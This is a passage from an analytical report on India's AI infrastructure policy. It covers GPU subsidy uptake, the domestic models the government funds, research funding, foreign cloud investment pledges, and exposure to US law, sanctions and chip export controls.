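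Despite the low price, users have taken up little of the pool. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, ANI reported. The pool's 38,000 GPUs could supply that much in ten days. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to keep eight GPUs busy for seven months. The total may leave out some of the computing given to the model builders, which need far more than a typical project.

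An official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", so the government would let the providers sell time to customers abroad. The government also plans to add 10,000 GPUs on new terms, buying five years of time on them and then giving it out to applicants. If the bids averaged ₹115 per GPU-hour and the GPUs ran around the clock, this would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's budget. The plan would also move the risk of idle chips from the providers to the taxpayer.

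### The models so far

The mission has chosen 20 models to support, 12 large and eight small, from more than 500 proposals. Twelve organisations are building them, including Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a group led by the engineering university IIT Bombay. The table combines the releases that Business Standard and ANI listed.

| Builder | Released | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters | Language models |
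| BharatGen | Several multilingual models | General models for Indian languages |
| Gnani.AI | A speech-to-speech model | Turns speech directly into speech |
| Avataar AI | Varya, 14 billion parameters | Video generation |
| Soket | EKA-1 | Foundation model |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B | Foundation models |

Other builders, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, expect to release theirs by early 2028.

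Several of these teams compete on language or price instead of trying to match the largest American models. Video models like Avataar's Varya usually start with random noise and clean it up in repeated steps. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said Varya needs four steps where others need 50, and that ₹100 would buy 211 seconds of video, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). At the launch, the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, called Varya an answer to people who say India can't make models. Varya does show that India can make them, but winning customers from foreign products is a harder test.

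The government also gets a share in some of the companies. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that it is set to take 1 to 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, as part of a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the mission spends too much on chips. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, which found that computing takes up over 40% of the budget. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages.

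His first point is weaker in 2026 than a few years earlier, because memory prices have risen and chips are scarce. His second is persuasive. The mission's data platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, but that number doesn't show whether any of them contains enough recorded speech to train a good model of, say, Santali. The low use of the GPU pool also supports him. If three American companies are going to install far more computing than the mission can afford, the government has a good reason to spend additional money on data.

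### The research fund and the sums compared

The Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) Fund is much larger than the mission but covers many industries. Modi launched it in November 2025 with ₹1 lakh crore over six years, or $12 billion by IANS's conversion. It offers long-term loans and equity for technologies including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing.

The fund gives money to professional fund managers and public agencies, which choose projects that have at least worked in a laboratory. It pays no more than half of a project's cost, so private investors have to provide the rest. Policy Circle points out that this guards against waste only if the investors would otherwise have stayed away. If they would have invested anyway, the fund just gives them cheaper capital.

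Little of the money had reached companies by late 2026. The government set aside ₹20,000 crore for the fund's first year but expected to use only ₹3,000 crore, according to Srivastav (2026). Indian Pharma Post's *Govt sanctions Rs 2000 crore under Rs 1 lakh crore RDI scheme* (2026) reports that by July the government had sanctioned ₹1,000 crore each for two public agencies and had paid ₹500 crore to one of them. In October it approved 19 more fund managers and committed ₹7,131 crore to them, according to Webindia123's *RDIF approves 19 fund managers with Rs 7,131 crore commitment* (2026). These commitments total 9% of the fund, and only part of that will go to AI.

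| Source of money | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | Five years from 2024 | $0.25 billion |
| RDI Fund, all technologies | $12 billion | Six years from 2025 | $2 billion |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google, AI and cloud only | About $53.5 billion | 2026 to 2030 | About $11.6 billion until 2029 |

The three companies' AI and cloud pledges are 43 times the mission's budget, but the two kinds of spending aren't substitutes. The companies are paying for capacity they will own or rent and then sell, while the mission pays for things that may never earn a profit, such as a speech model for a language with few speakers. A more useful comparison is with Andhra Pradesh's incentives for Google's hub, which are worth up to ₹22,002 crore, more than twice what the central government has budgeted for its whole AI programme.

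### Access for Indian firms

Supporters of the pledges argue that foreign data centres will make India an AI power. That will happen only if Indian firms can afford to rent the new capacity.

Demand for GPUs in India exceeds supply. Indian companies wait three to six months for them, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he would spend more on GPUs if he could get them. Price matters less in a start-up's first year, because cloud providers often give new companies free credits.

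This seems to conflict with an official's complaint of too little uptake, reported two weeks earlier in the same newspaper, but both could be right. Juspay wants to own GPUs or have them firmly allocated to it, while the mission offers subsidised time to approved applicants. A company that doesn't qualify, or can't wait for approval, gains nothing from idle chips in the government's pool. Some companies may also want newer chips than the H100s that made up most of the mission's first round. The shortage is therefore partly a problem of matching customers to chips, so new data centres would only partly solve it.

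Hyperscalers are good at this kind of matching. A customer with a credit card can rent a server for an afternoon without a committee's approval. But when chips are scarce, the customers who commit for longest get them first. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures told Business Standard that three-year commitments are the better way to secure capacity, but that start-ups struggle to forecast their needs that far ahead. Large foreign customers can do so easily. The newspaper also warned that bigger companies could lock up India's data-centre space and power even after chips become easier to buy.

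None of the three companies appears to have promised to reserve any capacity for Indian firms. In Visakhapatnam, Google's own products will compete with outside customers for the same machines. Andhra Pradesh could have asked for a reserved share in return for its incentives. Even 5% of the hub's first phase would be 20 megawatts, enough to run about 14,000 GPUs like the H100. That is over a third of the number in the mission's pool.

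### Skills and suppliers

The evidence that skills will spread is strongest in construction and operations. AdaniConneX will gain experience building hundreds of megawatts of data-centre capacity for a demanding customer, and it can use that experience on sites for Indian clients. Workers at Google's planned rack-assembly plant would learn to put together liquid-cooled AI systems. AWS has trained data-centre technicians near Hyderabad, though only 250 in more than three years.

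These skills are useful, but designing a model requires different ones. A technician who replaces a failed accelerator doesn't learn how the model running on it works. The capability centres are more likely to produce model builders, because their engineers write software and some later leave to start companies. Microsoft's large workforce in India therefore matters more as a source of model builders than its data centres.

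Indian suppliers will gain less than the size of the pledges suggests, because the most valuable parts come from abroad. They can supply cement, cables, transformers and cooling equipment. Their share would grow if they also made power electronics or server parts, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google have promised little beyond assembly and a preference for local suppliers.

### Do local data centres lead to local models?

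Indian developers have been able to rent servers in India from Microsoft since 2015 and from Amazon since 2016, but the models in the table above appeared only after the government began to subsidise computing. This suggests that having data centres nearby wasn't enough, though the timing isn't proof, since companies everywhere started building large language models around then.

A rough calculation shows how little computing a model of Sarvam's size needs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If a model with 105 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, that is:

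6 × 105 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. With 4,000 GPUs, it would take six and a half weeks and draw about 6 megawatts. At ₹92 an hour, the bill would be around ₹40 crore ($4.5 million). Failed runs and experiments can multiply that cost several times, while a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token costs less to train. Either way, India already had enough chips for the job before any of the pledges were made.

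The most capable models can take a hundred times as much computing, or 440 million GPU-hours. The mission's entire pool would need 16 months to supply that, whereas 400 megawatts of similar chips could do it in about two, so a large foreign data centre would expand what Indian builders could attempt. But at $2.50 per GPU-hour the rent would be $1.1 billion, almost the mission's whole budget and nearly four times what Sarvam is raising. A company with that much money could also rent the chips in another country. Money is the main obstacle for Indian builders that want to train such models, and a data centre in Visakhapatnam doesn't change that unless someone offers them a large discount.

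The companies are investing mainly in the use of AI, not in Indian models. Ashutosh Sharma, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, drew a similar distinction, saying that much of the spending in the United States goes towards models (Forrester's *Why Microsoft, Amazon, And Google Are Betting Billions Of Dollars*). Using AI may well be worth more to India than building models, since a hospital that reads scans faster benefits wherever the model was made.

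### How foreign law can reach a service in India

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US prosecutors demand data stored in India from any provider under US jurisdiction. Congress passed it after Microsoft had fought all the way to the Supreme Court against a 2013 demand for emails it kept in Ireland. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another valid order, which a provider can challenge in some cases. A customer can make the data unreadable to them by encrypting it and keeping the only key, but a cloud service normally needs to read data to process it.

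Sanctions can do more immediate damage, because they can stop a service altogether. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, has about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara in a new round of measures over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company that month.

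Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to India's Rediff for email (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that Microsoft was also blocking its access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension.

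Nayara Energy sued in Delhi. According to WorldECR (2025), the High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft then said it was "committed to supporting all its customers in India and worldwide" (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*) and was talking to the EU about keeping the service running (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025).

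Nayara said the court had closed the case in its favour. But the judge did not need to decide whether an American company may apply European sanctions to an Indian customer, because the services had already been restored. Nayara can return to court if the problem recurs, but other customers have no ruling to rely on.

More data centres in India would not have prevented the suspension. Microsoft controlled the accounts, so it could switch them off wherever the servers stood. Of its sovereign cloud products, probably only the disconnected one, which runs on the customer's own site, would have kept working. But Microsoft's business in India gave it a strong reason to respond to an Indian court, and the more it invests there, the more it could lose by ignoring one. The pledges therefore give India some extra leverage over the companies but also increase its dependence on them.

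### Imported chips

Indian ownership doesn't remove dependence on foreign suppliers, because no Indian factory makes advanced AI chips. GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. That country, which the article doesn't name, is Taiwan, and the leading designers are American. The IndiaAI Mission's own pool consists of imported chips, and the Hyderabad data centre planned by AM Intelligence, a company set up by the founders of the Indian energy firm Greenko, will also rely on them. AM Intelligence has ordered 9,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and plans to spend over $8 billion on its first 200 megawatts, according to Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs, plans $8 bn capex* (2026).

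To build a chip industry, India has approved 12 projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore ($18 billion), of which nine are packaging plants, two make specialised compound semiconductors and only one is a conventional chip factory, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). That factory will use older manufacturing processes, which can make chips for cars and appliances but not the best accelerators. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second programme, of ₹1.27 lakh crore, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). Even if that programme succeeds, India will probably still import its accelerators in 2030.

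The American government can therefore limit how much AI computing India has. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to about 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years unless buyers obtained special permission. The mission's 38,000 GPUs would have used up much of that allowance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

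The rule would have hurt Indian owners more than foreign ones. Large American cloud companies could have applied for a general permission to build abroad, within limits, without their chips counting against the national cap. A similar rule in future could leave Google's hub with chips while Jio or Yotta waited for licences. Having both Indian and foreign owners gives India modest protection against a change in US policy.

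### Who should own the computing

The Indian government wants both foreign investment and more independence. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed the three companies' pledges among the strengths of India's AI infrastructure, and argued that Indian and foreign investment together would keep models and data within the country. Later that month it contrasted India, where GPUs are shared, with countries where a few corporations control the most advanced infrastructure, but if the pledges go ahead, three foreign corporations will control a large part of India's.

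Business Standard reported in November 2026 that officials may ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' leading models and AI agents completely. Defence bodies, which are already developing models that run offline, are to review how they could use the mission's models. Keeping foreign AI out of the most sensitive uses is sensible in principle, but a department that switches to a much weaker model gives up some of the benefit of AI in exchange for control.

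The companies argue that their investment makes India more independent. Satya Nadella wrote that Microsoft's money would help build the "sovereign capabilities needed for India's AI first future", and Amazon described its plans as aligned with India's national priorities (Open Magazine). They are partly right, because India could not soon build as much capacity by itself. But sovereignty normally includes the power to keep a service running when a foreign government wants it stopped, and most of the products they sell don't give India that power.

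Nayara argued most forcefully for Indian control, calling the suspension a "dangerous precedent for corporate overreach" that raised concerns about India's energy system, according to S&P Global. The argument is stronger for AI, because a company may find a model built into its daily operations harder to replace than email. But Indian ownership wouldn't fully solve the problem, since an Indian provider with large sales in Europe might also drop a sanctioned customer to protect those sales.

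At AM Intelligence's price, an Indian owner would pay $60 billion for the 1.5 gigawatts of AI data centres that the three companies' pledges could fund, about 48 times the mission's budget. Protecting only essential services would cost far less. Nayara mainly lost email, messaging and access to its files, which need few servers and no accelerators.
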